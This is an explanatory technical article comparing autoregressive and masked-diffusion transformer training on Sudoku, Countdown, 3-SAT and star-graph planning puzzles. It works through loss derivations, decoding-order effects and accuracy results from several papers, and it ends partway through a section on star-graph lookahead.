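# Autoregressive and masked-diffusion training on Sudoku and planning puzzles

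## The puzzles and the two training objectives

Autoregressive training and masked-diffusion training are two ways to teach a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, to produce sequences of symbols. In autoregressive training, the method behind most widely used language models, the network learns to predict each symbol from the symbols before it, and afterwards it generates its output from left to right. In masked-diffusion training, the network learns to restore a randomly hidden part of each example from the part still visible, and afterwards it can fill in its output in any order. Logic and planning puzzles are convenient for comparing the two methods because a short program can check every answer and the experimenter knows exactly what was in the training data.

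The same kind of network, given the same solved puzzles, can turn into a very different solver depending on which training it gets. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, trained transformers of the GPT-2 design both ways on 100,000 solved Sudokus. The masked model solved all of the 1,000 test puzzles; the left-to-right model solved 20.7% of them. (The advantage does not hold for every task. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, also saw left-to-right models fail on Sudoku, but in their experiments ordinary masked training could not reliably learn linear regression from examples in the input.)

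Two such models differ in more than their prediction tasks, though. The masked model first filled in the cells where its predictions had the highest probability, while the left-to-right model had to start in the top-left corner. The masked model's network also let every position use information from every other position, while the left-to-right network only passes information forwards. We need some care to work out how much of the gap each difference explains. We start with exactly what each model has to predict.

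### The puzzles

In Sudoku the solver fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, every column and every one of the nine 3×3 boxes contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Some cells come already filled (the clues), and a proper puzzle has exactly one solution. This one, with a dot for each blank, is from the data of Ye and colleagues:

```
puzzle                    solution

. 8 . | . 5 . | . 6 .     7 8 9 | 2 5 1 | 3 6 4
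4 6 . | 9 . 7 | 1 . 8     4 6 2 | 9 3 7 | 1 5 8
. . 5 | . . . | . 2 9     1 3 5 | 4 6 8 | 7 2 9
------+-------+------     ------+-------+------
9 7 . | . . 6 | 5 . .     9 7 8 | 3 1 6 | 5 4 2
. . . | 8 7 2 | . 3 1     5 4 6 | 8 7 2 | 9 3 1
3 . . | . 4 9 | . . .     3 2 1 | 5 4 9 | 8 7 6
------+-------+------     ------+-------+------
. . 4 | . 2 5 | . . 3     8 9 4 | 7 2 5 | 6 1 3
. 1 . | . . . | 4 8 .     2 1 7 | 6 9 3 | 4 8 5
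6 . 3 | 1 . . | . . 7     6 5 3 | 1 8 4 | 2 9 7
```

A cell's candidate set is the set of digits it can still take, given the filled cells. For the cell in row 2, column 8, the row already has 1, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which leaves 2, 3 and 5. Column 8 already has 2 and 3, so elimination leaves 5 as the only candidate, and the cell must be 5.

The top-left corner is harder. Its row, column and box rule out 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, leaving 1, 2 and 7. To narrow these down, the solver first fills four other cells, some of which can only be solved after others. Row 2, column 3 must be 2, and row 3, column 2 must be 3. With that 3 in place, row 3, column 7 must be 7, and then row 3, column 1 must be 1. Now only 7 is left for the corner.

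Harder puzzles need more advanced strategies. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) used a solver program with seven strategies. Two of them write a digit into a cell, and the other five only remove candidates, sometimes by comparing cells in different rows, columns and boxes. Some puzzles can't be solved with these strategies alone, so a solver has to guess a digit, follow the consequences and undo the guess if it leads to a contradiction. Shah and colleagues dropped every puzzle on which their program got stuck, which left 1.9 million.

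A transformer needs a sequence, so the grid is usually written row by row, with 0 for a blank. The puzzle above becomes a string of 81 digits beginning 080050060460907108. The cell in row $r$ and column $c$ is at position $9(r-1)+c$, so the corner is at position 1 of the answer, and the four cells that settled it are at positions 12, 20, 25 and 19. A model that writes the answer from left to right has to produce the corner's 7 before it has written any of those four cells. This requires lookahead, which means working out later steps in order to choose the current step correctly.

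The format varies between experiments. Ye and colleagues put the 81 digits of the solution after the 81 digits of the puzzle. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) also puts the puzzle and solution in one sequence, which has 180 tokens. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) uses a single grid, in which the blank cells are the hidden symbols the network must restore. Shah and colleagues list each cell as a row, a column and a value, so even a left-to-right model can write the cells in any order.

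In Countdown, the solver must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. For the numbers 97, 38, 3 and 17 and the target 14, a solution is 97−38=59, 59−17=42, 42/3=14. The first equation is hard to choose because 97+38=135 is just as correct as 97−38=59, and only the later equations can show which of the two leads to the target.

In 3-SAT the solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition gives a value for each of three variables and holds if at least one of them has its stated value. Ye and colleagues write "1,-4,-5" for the condition that variable 1 is true or variable 4 is false or variable 5 is false. The answer "1,2,3,-4,5" makes variable 4 false and the rest true. They set the number of conditions near the point where conventional solvers slow down, which by their formula is about 41 for five variables.

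The Zebra puzzle (or Einstein puzzle) is the one with neighbours, houses and drinks. A small example from Shah and colleagues has Ali, Rose and Randy standing in a row. Their houses are gold, silver and indigo; their drinks are orange juice, beer and coffee. There are five clues:

1. The orange juice drinker is immediately to the left of the coffee drinker.
2. The beer drinker is somewhere to the left of the person with the indigo house.
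3. Rose is first.
4. Randy does not drink orange juice.
5. Randy has the gold house.

Orange juice and coffee cannot take the first two places, because beer would then be last and clue 2 requires someone to its right. The drinks from left to right are therefore beer, orange juice and coffee. Randy is not first and does not drink orange juice, so he is third. Ali is second, which leaves Rose first. Randy has the gold house, and Rose cannot have the indigo one because someone must be to its left, so Rose has the silver house and Ali the indigo one. The actual training puzzles use numbers instead of names and colours, and have three to six people with three to six attributes each.

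The last task, the star graph, looks almost too easy. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed it as a minimal test of lookahead. Several arms leave a centre, and the solver has to name the path from the centre to the end of one particular arm. Suppose that the arms are 4→7→2→6 and 4→9→5→3, and that the goal is 3. The input is a shuffled list of the edges plus the start and the goal:

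```
edges: 9,5  4,7  5,3  4,9  2,6  7,2     start: 4     goal: 3
answer: 4 9 5 3
```

Two edges leave node 4, and nothing near it shows which one leads to node 3. Working backwards from 3 involves no choice, because the only edge into 3 comes from 5 and the only edge into 5 comes from 9. The node numbers change at random from graph to graph, so memorising paths does not help. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) describes such graphs by the number of arms $d$ and the number of nodes per arm $l$, counting the centre. This gives $1+d(l-1)$ nodes, or seven in this example.

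### Predicting the next token

A token is one unit from the network's fixed vocabulary. Each digit in these Sudoku strings is a token, as is each node number in the star graph. At each position it has to predict, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training loss for that position is $-\log p$, where $p is the probability it gave to the correct token. The loss is 0 if the network gives the correct token a probability of 1, and $\log 9$, about 2.2, if it spreads the probability evenly over nine digits.

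Write $c$ for the puzzle and $x_1,\dots,x_L$ for the $L$ tokens of the correct answer. The left-to-right loss is the sum of these costs when each token has the puzzle and all the earlier answer tokens as its context:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{left-to-right}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training averages the loss over many puzzles and changes $\theta$ to lower it.

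The earlier tokens in this formula are the correct ones, taken from the solved puzzle. When the network learns to predict the second node after the centre of a star graph, its input contains the true first node, even if the network would have got that node wrong. This is called teacher forcing. After training, the network has to continue from its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing these two phases because a model can go wrong in either one, for different reasons.

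In principle this loss can lead to a perfect solver. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of any sequence into next-token probabilities,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

so for any task there is some next-token predictor that gets everything right. The chain rule is silent on whether training will find that predictor, or how many examples it would take.

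In a transformer, attention moves information between positions. Left-to-right models use causal attention, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. They need this restriction because training computes all the predictions in one pass over the complete string. Without it, the model could predict the third digit by copying it from the input.

### Predicting hidden tokens

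Masked training starts from the same solved puzzles. For each one it draws a masking rate $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1, then replaces each answer token by a special mask token with probability $\lambda$, independently of the others. The clues stay visible. Call the set of masked positions $M$ and the visible part of the answer $x_{\text{vis}}$. Each hidden token has a cost of the same kind as before, $\ell_i = -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid c, x_{\text{vis}})$. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, define the loss as the sum of these costs, divided by the masking rate and then averaged:

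$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\sum_{i\in M} \ell_i}{\lambda} \right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over masking rates and masks. At $\lambda = 0.25$ about a quarter of the answer is hidden, and each hidden token's cost counts four times. At $\lambda = 0.9$ nearly everything is hidden and each cost counts about 1.1 times. The factor $1/\lambda$ makes up for the smaller number of predictions at low masking rates. The word "diffusion" comes from viewing this as a gradual process: noise, in the form of masks, spreads over the answer until nothing is left, and the network learns to run the process backwards.

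Masked models normally use bidirectional attention, in which every position can use information from every other. This does not reveal the answers, because the input has a mask token at every position the model must predict. Bidirectional attention also lets the internal representation of each clue depend on the whole grid. In a causal network, the positions that hold the first row of clues receive nothing from the ninth row, and only later positions can combine the two.

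A comparison between the two kinds of model usually changes both the predictions and the attention, even when a paper describes its architectures as equal. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes its masked model by removing the causal mask from its autoregressive model and adding an input for the masking rate. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) sets out to vary only the order of prediction, but its left-to-right model uses causal attention and its masked model uses full attention. Trainin and colleagues also use a shared backbone, and they switch the attention along with the training procedure.

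*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can keep causal attention and still learn to predict tokens in any order. The researchers fed it the tokens in shuffled order and told it at each step which position to predict next. On web text, it learned markedly more slowly at the start than an ordinary GPT of the same size. This slowdown may not carry over to a Sudoku grid, since left to right is a natural order for text.

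### Why the masked loss is an average over all orders

A *subproblem* is a single prediction task, defined by a target position and the set of visible tokens. Counting subproblems shows concretely how the two objectives differ, and the four-token answer 4 9 5 3 from the star graph is short enough to count them by hand.

Left-to-right training has four subproblems: predicting position 1 with no other answer token visible, position 2 given position 1, position 3 given the first two, and position 4 given the first three. In masked training, any of the four positions can be the target, and each of the other three can be visible or hidden, which gives $4 \times 2^3 = 32$ subproblems. Their difficulty varies widely. Predicting position 2 from position 1 alone requires choosing between the two arms, while predicting it from position 3 alone requires finding the one edge that ends in 5.

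The 32 subproblems do not count equally. Consider one of them in which $k$ answer tokens are visible and $L-k$ are hidden. At masking rate $\lambda$ that exact mask comes up with probability $\lambda^{L-k}(1-\lambda)^k$. Multiplying by $1/\lambda$ and averaging over all masking rates gives its weight in the loss:

$$\int_0^1 \lambda^{L-k-1}(1-\lambda)^k \, d\lambda = \frac{k!\,(L-k-1)!}{L!}.$$

For $L=4$ this works out as follows.

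| Visible answer tokens | Number of subproblems | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The factor $1/\lambda$ gives each number of visible tokens the same total weight. Without it the totals would be 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and training would give much more weight to answers with almost nothing filled in. Left-to-right training has the same totals as the table, because it makes exactly one prediction for each number of visible answer tokens, but it puts each unit of weight on a single subproblem instead of spreading it over several.

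Suppose that training instead used no masks, but shuffled the positions into a random order and predicted the tokens one at a time, each from those before it in the shuffle. A particular subproblem with $k$ visible positions comes up when those positions come first, in any of $k!$ arrangements, followed by the target and then the remaining $L-k-1$ positions in any arrangement. This happens in $k!\,(L-k-1)!$ of the $L!$ possible orders, the same fraction as with masks. With four tokens, for example, the task of predicting position 2 given only position 3 comes up in the orders that begin 3, 2, which are 2 of the 24, or 1/12.

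Every subproblem therefore has the same weight in both schemes, and the two losses are equal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left( -\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\big(x_{\pi(j)} \mid c, x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(j-1)}\big) \right),$$

with $\pi$ a random order of the positions. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, prove the equality by this kind of counting. Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, had derived it from the general theory of diffusion models, and they credit earlier versions of the idea to Uria and colleagues in 2014 and Hoogeboom and colleagues in 2022. The counting argument needs the network's prediction to depend only on the visible tokens, with no separate input for the masking rate. That costs nothing, since Ou and colleagues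 also show that the correct prediction does not depend on the masking rate once the visible tokens are fixed.

A left-to-right model, seen this way, is a masked model that trains on one order out of $L!$. For short answers the two still have a fair amount in common: with four tokens, the four left-to-right subproblems carry a sixth of the masked loss. For an 81-token Sudoku answer the same calculation gives about 0.03%. There are $81 \times 2^{80}$ subproblems in that case, around $10^{26}$, against 81 for the left-to-right model. The masked Sudoku model of Ye and colleagues went through its 100,000 puzzles 300 times, which comes to roughly a billion individual predictions, so it can have met only a vanishing fraction of its subproblems. Whatever it can do on the rest, it has to carry over from similar ones. (Some of them turn out to be beyond any practical amount of training.)

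These counts apply when the puzzle is given and the model predicts only the answer, as in most of the Sudoku experiments. Trainin and colleagues trained both their models on the whole string, including the graph description, because training on the path alone needed many more examples. At test time, their models still received the graph and generated only the path.

### From a trained network to an answer

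The left-to-right model writes its answer one token at a time. The network reads the puzzle and outputs probabilities for the first answer token. The decoding program either picks the most probable token or samples one from the probabilities, then appends it to the input. The network runs again for the second token, and so on to the end, without changing any earlier token.

The masked model starts with the puzzle followed by an answer made up entirely of mask tokens. One run of the network gives probabilities for every masked position. The left-to-right program chose only the next token, but here the decoding program chooses both which positions to fill and which token to put in each. It fills those positions and runs the network again. The basic version picks positions at random, but the program can also use one of several rules based on how certain the network's predictions are. Filled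 positions usually stay unchanged.

The number of steps is adjustable. Kim and No fill one position per step when they compare orders. Ye and colleagues take 20 steps for a Sudoku answer of 81 tokens, filling about four positions in each. Filling several positions in one step is risky because the program chooses each token without regard to the others chosen in that step.

A toy formula that requires only $x_1$ or $x_2$ to be true shows the risk. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and suppose that the three valid answers (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common in the data. A perfect model gives each variable a 1/3 probability of being 0. If the program draws both variables independently in the same step, it still gets the invalid answer (0,0) one time in nine. Drawing one variable and running the network again before drawing the other removes the problem, because after $x_1=0$ the model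 gives $x_2=1$ a probability of 1.

It also makes no difference which variable goes first. Take the answer (1,0). Starting with $x_1$, the model produces it with probability $2/3 \times 1/2 = 1/3$. Starting with $x_2$, it is $1/3 \times 1 = 1/3$. The chain rule guarantees this in general, since it can split a sequence in any order as well as from left to right:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{L} p\big(x_{\pi(j)} \mid c, x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(j-1)}\big) = p(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid c) \quad \text{for every order } \pi.$$

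Kim and colleagues use this to show that a masked model with no errors on any subproblem would generate the same distribution of answers in every order, provided that it fills one position at a time. The conclusion is stronger for Sudoku because a proper puzzle has only one solution. A perfect model would give every cell's correct digit a probability of 1 from the start, and could fill the whole grid in one step. The corner cell from earlier takes more computation to solve, but given the clues, its digit is no more uncertain than any other.

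Real networks make errors, and their errors are larger on some subproblems than on others. In the two-variable example, suppose the network is perfect except for one subproblem: after $x_1=0$, it gives $x_2=1$ a probability of 0.7 instead of 1. Decoding $x_1$ first then produces the invalid answer with probability $1/3 \times 0.3 = 0.1$. Decoding $x_2$ first never produces it, because that order never involves that subproblem.

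A model that filled each blank correctly 99% of the time, independently, would complete only 63% of puzzles with 46 blanks, like the grid above. Papers therefore report two scores, *cell accuracy* (the share of blank cells filled correctly) and *puzzle accuracy* (the share of puzzles solved completely), which are not directly comparable. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same puzzles. For one decoding order, *Scheduling Thoughts* reports a cell accuracy of 96.18% and a puzzle accuracy of 76.6%, which is much higher than it would be if mistakes were independent.

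An experiment by Kim and colleagues, on harder Sudokus than Ye and colleagues used, shows how much the order of filling cells can matter for a real network. They trained a masked model with six million parameters, then changed only the rule for choosing which cells to fill next. The model solved 6.88% of the puzzles when it chose cells at random and 89.49% when it chose them based on its own predicted probabilities.

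## How large the accuracy gap is and what the comparisons hold fixed

Changing the rule for choosing cells raised one masked model's accuracy by more than 80 points, but that result only compares a masked model with itself. To find out why masked models beat left-to-right ones, we need to compare both in the same experiment and know what else differed between them. We start with the results of Ye and colleagues, who ran both kinds of training on Sudoku, Countdown and 3-SAT.

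### Sudoku, Countdown and 3-SAT

The masked model that solved all 1,000 of their Sudoku test puzzles has only 6 million parameters (adjustable weights). Larger left-to-right models did not come close. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA, a family of pretrained language models from Meta, and the version with 13 billion parameters solved 32.9%. That beats the 20.7% of the left-to-right model they trained from scratch, but it is a poor return on a network more than 2,000 times the size of the masked one. (They used LoRA, a method that leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. Full fine-tuning might have done somewhat better.)

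The left-to-right model solves 20.7% of the puzzles, far more than guessing would, since a single wrong digit makes a solution wrong. It has clearly learned something about Sudoku, but it makes at least one mistake in most grids.

Countdown problems get harder with more starting numbers, so they show how the accuracy gap changes with difficulty. Ye and colleagues generated 500,000 problems each for three, four and five numbers, and held out a tenth of the targets for testing. With three numbers, the gap is small. At 85 million parameters, the left-to-right model solves 95.9% and the masked model 99.5%. The gap is larger with four and five numbers.

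| Model | Parameters | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, from scratch | 6 million | 31.9% | 4.3% |
| Left-to-right, from scratch | 85 million | 45.8% | 5.1% |
| Left-to-right, from scratch | 303 million | 41.3% | 4.5% |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 51.1% | 7.4% |
| D3PM (older masked method) | 85 million | 83.1% | 27.6% |
| Masked model of Ye and colleagues | 6 million | 52.0% | 27.0% |
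| Masked model of Ye and colleagues | 85 million | 91.5% | 46.6% |
| Masked model of Ye and colleagues | 303 million | 88.3% | 39.0% |

The 303-million-parameter networks did worse than the 85-million-parameter ones under both kinds of training, probably for lack of data. With a million training problems instead of 500,000, the large left-to-right model rose to 53.3% on four-number problems and the large masked model to 95.6%, leaving a gap of about 42 points.

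The best masked-diffusion scores use two refinements, a loss that gives extra weight to tokens the network still predicts badly and the *confidence rule*, which fills the positions where the most probable token has the highest probability. D3PM uses the plain loss and fills positions in random order, but still reaches 83.1% on four numbers. Ye and colleagues got the same score from their own model without either refinement. Adding the confidence rule raised it to 88.5%, and the best choice of loss weights raised it to 91.5%.

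On four-number problems, the best masked model scores 46 points higher than the left-to-right model, and a masked model with a plain loss and a random decoding order achieves 37 of those points. On five-number problems, the same setup closes a little over half of the gap. In the Sudoku experiments of Kim and colleagues, by contrast, random-order decoding solved almost nothing.

On Countdown, the left-to-right model makes more arithmetic errors in later equations. Ye and colleagues checked the arithmetic in each equation of its four-number answers, ignoring whether the equation was a sensible step towards the target. The first equation was wrong 0.2% of the time, the second 7.2% and the third 48.9%. The model can evidently do arithmetic, since it almost never gets the first equation wrong, so the errors in the third must have another cause.

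Take one of their examples, with the numbers 16, 4, 40 and 51 and the target 87. The left-to-right model wrote 51−40=11, then 16×4=64, then 11+64=87. The first two equations are correct, but they leave 11 and 64, and no operation on those two numbers gives 87. The sum is 75, the difference is 53, the product is 704, and 64 does not divide by 11. At this point the model can write a correct equation or it can write one that ends in the target, but it cannot do both. Every solution in the training data ends in the target, and here the model ended in the target too. (A correct solution is 16/4=4, 40+51=91, 91−4=87.)

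The mistake was choosing 51−40, but it only shows up as an error two equations later. Ye and colleagues call this "The Regretful Compromise". They found that the left-to-right model first went wrong at the first equation far more often than the masked model did. The masked model can fail in the same way. Given 42, 47, 9 and 14 and the target 81, it wrote 47−42=5, 14×5=70 and then 9+70=81, although 9+70 is 79.

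One way to improve the left-to-right model is to train it on written records of searches, so that it learns to try out combinations in text before answering. Stream-of-Search, a 2024 method that does this, reached 54.2% accuracy on Countdown puzzles with four numbers, using a model with 250 million parameters. The left-to-right model trained without search records reached 45.8%, and the diffusion model reached 91.5%. With five numbers, a single search record can run to 60,000 tokens, while the answer averages 35.

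A large pretrained left-to-right model also scored far below the masked model when it was only prompted. Ye and colleagues tested their four-number models on the Game of 24, which is Countdown with a fixed target of 24. The masked model solved 76.0% and the left-to-right model of the same size 18.8%. GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it answered directly and 4.0% when it wrote out its reasoning. It reached 74.0% only inside Tree of Thoughts, a program that has the model propose partial solutions, evaluate them and back up when they look bad. That took 186 times as many tokens as the small masked model used. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so these results are weak evidence about newer language models, but they show that a left-to-right model can reach about the same accuracy when an external program runs the search.

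On 3-SAT with five variables, the masked model did well and the left-to-right model was only slightly behind. Both got worse with seven and nine variables, and the gap between them grew. The answers are only 9 to 17 tokens long, including commas, so the gap does not require long answers.

### Filling the whole answer in one step

The masked model normally builds a Countdown answer over 20 steps. Ye and colleagues also ran it with one step, so that it predicted every token of the answer in a single pass. It still solved 75% of the four-number problems and 12.7% of the five-number ones, compared with 45.8% and 5.1% for the left-to-right model.

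The one-step result is the most informative in the paper for separating the effect of training from that of decoding order, because one-step decoding has no order. Both models predict the first answer token from the puzzle alone. The left-to-right model predicts each later token from the puzzle and the tokens it has already generated, while the masked model still has only the puzzle. The masked model is more accurate even though it never has more of the answer to work from and must produce all three equations in a single pass.

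It doesn't win through extra computing at test time either. A left-to-right network can store its results for earlier positions and reuse them, since later tokens never change them. It therefore processes each token about once. A four-number problem and its answer average 38 tokens together, so both models do roughly 38 tokens' worth of work. If anything the left-to-right model has an advantage, because it gets to run its layers again for each new token and can build on its earlier results. (In practice the one-step masked model was ten times faster, since a graphics processor can handle all positions at the same time.)

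The masked model's advantage in this test must therefore come from the trained network. The remaining possible causes are the training objective, the attention and the amount of training.

Going from 1 step to 20 raised accuracy from 75% to 91.5% on four-number problems, and from 12.7% to 46.6% on the harder five-number problems. The one-step model already has nearly two thirds of the 20-step model's lead over the autoregressive model on four-number problems, but less than a fifth of it on five-number problems. These shares are rough because choosing all the tokens independently can also lower the one-step model's accuracy.

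### Newer comparisons on Sudoku

Two 2026 papers, *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* (Sakurai, Pynadath and colleagues) and *Simplex Diffusion Models*, each propose a new type of diffusion model and train autoregressive and masked-diffusion models on Sudoku as baselines. Both keep the baselines closely matched, and neither team had much reason to favor one baseline over the other.

Sakurai and colleagues used networks of 25 to 29 million parameters with the same number of layers and the same width. They trained each model for 20,000 steps on the same 48,000 puzzles, all with 30 clues, and tested it on 2,000 puzzles with more clues and 2,000 with fewer.

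| Clues | Left-to-right | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16.4% | 98.1% |
| 35 | 4.1% | 85.8% |
| 30 | 0.7% | 47.1% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 11.9% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| 17 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The size of the gap depends on the puzzles. It is 82 points with 40 clues and 46 points with 30. With 17 clues, the fewest a proper puzzle can have, both models fail. The perfect score of Ye and colleagues may partly reflect easier puzzles, since the example from their data shown earlier has 35 clues, which is on the easy side of this table.

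The masked model here did not use the confidence rule. Its decoder unmasks positions at random and draws each digit from the predicted probabilities. So the 47.1% at 30 clues, like the 83.1% on Countdown, owes nothing to a clever choice of what to fill next. (It could still owe something to the difference between a random order and a row-by-row one.)

Sakurai and colleagues also gave the models a grid with no clues, where any valid grid counts as a success. The left-to-right model produced a valid grid 8.5% of the time and the masked model 22.0%. The left-to-right model does twice as well on an empty grid as on a puzzle with 35 clues, even though it has many more cells to fill. On an empty grid, many different solutions are acceptable, and the model only has to avoid placing digits that make the grid impossible to complete. With clues, it has to find the one grid that they allow, and it has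 to write the top rows before it has worked through the rest. Neither model had trained on empty grids, so the exact numbers probably don't mean much.

*Simplex Diffusion Models* has a similar set-up with more training. Both models have 28.6 million parameters and train for 50,000 steps on 200,000 puzzles with 30 clues. The left-to-right model solved 3.1% and the masked model 69.4%. About nine points of the masked score come from tuning the masking rate, which left-to-right training doesn't have. The masked model solved 60.1% when masking rates were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and 69.4% when training concentrated on the rates where the loss was changing fastest.

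Adding *self-conditioning* made a much bigger difference, raising the masked model's accuracy to 99.3%. An ordinary masked model keeps nothing from the previous step except the tokens it has filled in. With self-conditioning, the network also receives its own internal representation from that step, so partial conclusions about the empty cells can carry over. The left-to-right model already had a similar advantage over the ordinary masked baseline, since each new token can draw on the stored results for all the earlier ones.

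Wang and colleagues found the most extreme gap. Their left-to-right models solved 0% of the puzzles at 22, 67 and 134 million parameters, while the masked models solved nearly all of them. (Their table of configurations lists smaller Sudoku models, with roughly 12, 30 and 60 million parameters.) The masked model still solved over 90% with only five decoding steps. To help both models with the grid's layout, they also labeled each cell's row, column and box. The masked model learned faster with the labels, but the left-to-right model stayed at 0%.

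That 0% is hard to compare with the other scores because Wang and colleagues do not report how many clues their puzzles have. It would be consistent with the table above if the puzzles had 25 clues or fewer, but surprising if they had 40.

These teams trained left-to-right models successfully on other tasks, which makes it less likely that a left-to-right score this low comes from a badly trained baseline. The left-to-right models of Wang and colleagues learned the linear regression task that models given ordinary masked training failed to learn. In *Simplex Diffusion Models*, a left-to-right model solved 62.6% of a set of school maths problems by writing short Python programs, while the best masked model solved 45.8%.

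The maths result does point to a smaller problem with the Sudoku baselines. On maths, the left-to-right model scored 62.6% when it always took the most probable token, but only 52.6% when it sampled tokens from the predicted probabilities. Sakurai and colleagues used sampling on Sudoku. Taking the most probable digit would probably have helped their left-to-right model a little, but it seems unlikely to have closed the 46-point gap.

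### What else differs between the two models

The table lists what each comparison keeps the same for both models. It has no column for attention because none of these comparisons separates attention from the training objective.

| Comparison | Network size | Amount of training | Computing at test time | Can the left-to-right model write out working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, Sudoku | several sizes | different | different | no |
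| Ye and colleagues, Countdown | same | different | about the same in the one-step test | only in Stream-of-Search |
| Wang and colleagues | same | same | different | no |
| Sakurai and colleagues | nearly the same | same | different | no |
| *Simplex Diffusion Models* | same | same | different | no |

Ye and colleagues trained their masked model on Sudoku for 300 epochs and the left-to-right model for only 40. On Countdown, the figures were 600 and 40. The gap in the number of predictions is smaller, because a left-to-right model predicts every answer token in each epoch, while a masked model predicts only the hidden ones, about half on average. For one Sudoku, the left-to-right model makes 40 × 81 = 3,240 predictions over training and the masked model makes about 300 × 40 = 12,000, nearly four times as many.

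More training would probably not have let the left-to-right model catch up. Ye and colleagues trained it until it stopped improving, and its training curve rises quickly and then levels off. The 2026 papers are better evidence because both models were trained for the same number of steps. The masked model was still more accurate, even though it had only about half as many predictions to learn from in those steps.

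The left-to-right model of Sakurai and colleagues may have memorised its 48,000 training puzzles. It trained for 20,000 steps of 256 puzzles, which is 107 passes through the training set, and it had the same predictions to make on every pass, while the masked model got new masks each time. Memorisation could partly explain why the left-to-right model solved 4.1% of puzzles with 35 clues, while that of Ye and colleagues solved 20.7% after 40 passes through twice as many training puzzles. Another reason may be that Sakurai and colleagues' model never trained on puzzles with that many clues.

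The masked model of Ye and colleagues uses about twenty times as much computation per Sudoku at test time as a left-to-right model that stores its earlier results, even though it takes 20 decoding steps instead of 81. Each masked step runs the network on the whole sequence of 162 tokens, puzzle included, so 20 steps require 3,240 token computations, compared with about 162 for the left-to-right model. In the one-step test on Countdown, the masked model keeps a good part of its lead without this extra computation. The closest Sudoku comparison is the five-step result of Wang and colleagues, where the masked model still uses about five times as much computation.

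In all the Sudoku comparisons here, the left-to-right model must answer without writing out intermediate steps. A person filling in a Sudoku in ink from the top-left corner, with no pencil for notes, would also do badly. Stream-of-Search is the only trained model in this group that can write out some intermediate steps, and it scored eight points higher than a model a third of its size. Better intermediate steps might widen that gap. The Sudoku scores therefore show how well left-to-right models do when they must answer immediately, not whether they can solve Sudoku at all.

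The difference in attention is the hardest to dismiss. One hint that it may account for a good part of the gap is that the advantage is not specific to masks. Some diffusion models corrupt a training example by replacing digits with random other digits, and the network has to work out which ones are wrong. One such model, tested by Sakurai and colleagues, solves 48.7% of the 30-clue puzzles, about the same as the masked model. On Countdown, a diffusion model that adds noise to continuous vectors instead of hiding tokens reaches 73.4% on four numbers. These methods train the network on quite different prediction tasks, but in all of them it works on the whole answer at once. In the matched Sudoku comparison, the networks that work this way also use bidirectional attention.

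The second hint comes from hybrid models that Wang and colleagues tested on Sudoku. One fills the grid in blocks from top to bottom, working like a masked model inside each block but unable to attend to later blocks. It solved about 85% of the puzzles. Another, called Jigsaw, starts with the block whose predictions are most certain and writes the digits inside it from left to right with causal attention. It solved nearly all of them. A model can therefore solve most Sudokus while filling blocks in a fixed top-to-bottom order, or while writing from left to right within a block. Both hybrids are built on the bidirectional network, unlike the plain left-to-right model, which solved 0%. This makes attention a plausible cause of the gap, although the hybrids also differ from the left-to-right model in what they train on.

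Separating the effect of the training objective from that of the attention requires changing the objective while keeping the attention fixed. Xue and colleagues did this with Any-Order GPT, but on web text. The same experiment on Sudoku would show how much any-order training achieves when the network can only pass information forwards. It would also be useful to run the opposite experiment, with a model that writes the solution from left to right but reads the clues with bidirectional attention. If that model solved most puzzles, much of the accuracy gain now attributed to masked training would be due to the attention.

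## Why left-to-right training can fail at the deciding token

The effects of the training objective and attention are easier to separate on the star graph than on Sudoku, because only one token of the star graph's answer is hard to predict and researchers have varied almost everything else about the task.

### One hard token and several easy ones

The graph from earlier has the arms 4→7→2→6 and 4→9→5→3, and the goal is 3. The answer is 4 9 5 3, which gives a left-to-right model four predictions to learn from.

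| Token to predict | Answer tokens given | What the prediction takes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | copy the start node |
| 9 | 4 | find the edge into 3, which comes from 5, then the edge into 5, which comes from 9 |
| 5 | 4 9 | find the edge out of 9 |
| 3 | 4 9 5 | find the edge out of 5, or copy the goal |

Only the 9, the deciding token, requires lookahead. Once it is in place, the model can find each later token by looking up one edge. On an arm of $l$ nodes, counting the centre, finding the deciding token takes $l-2$ lookups in a row, and the model has to do them all internally before it writes anything.

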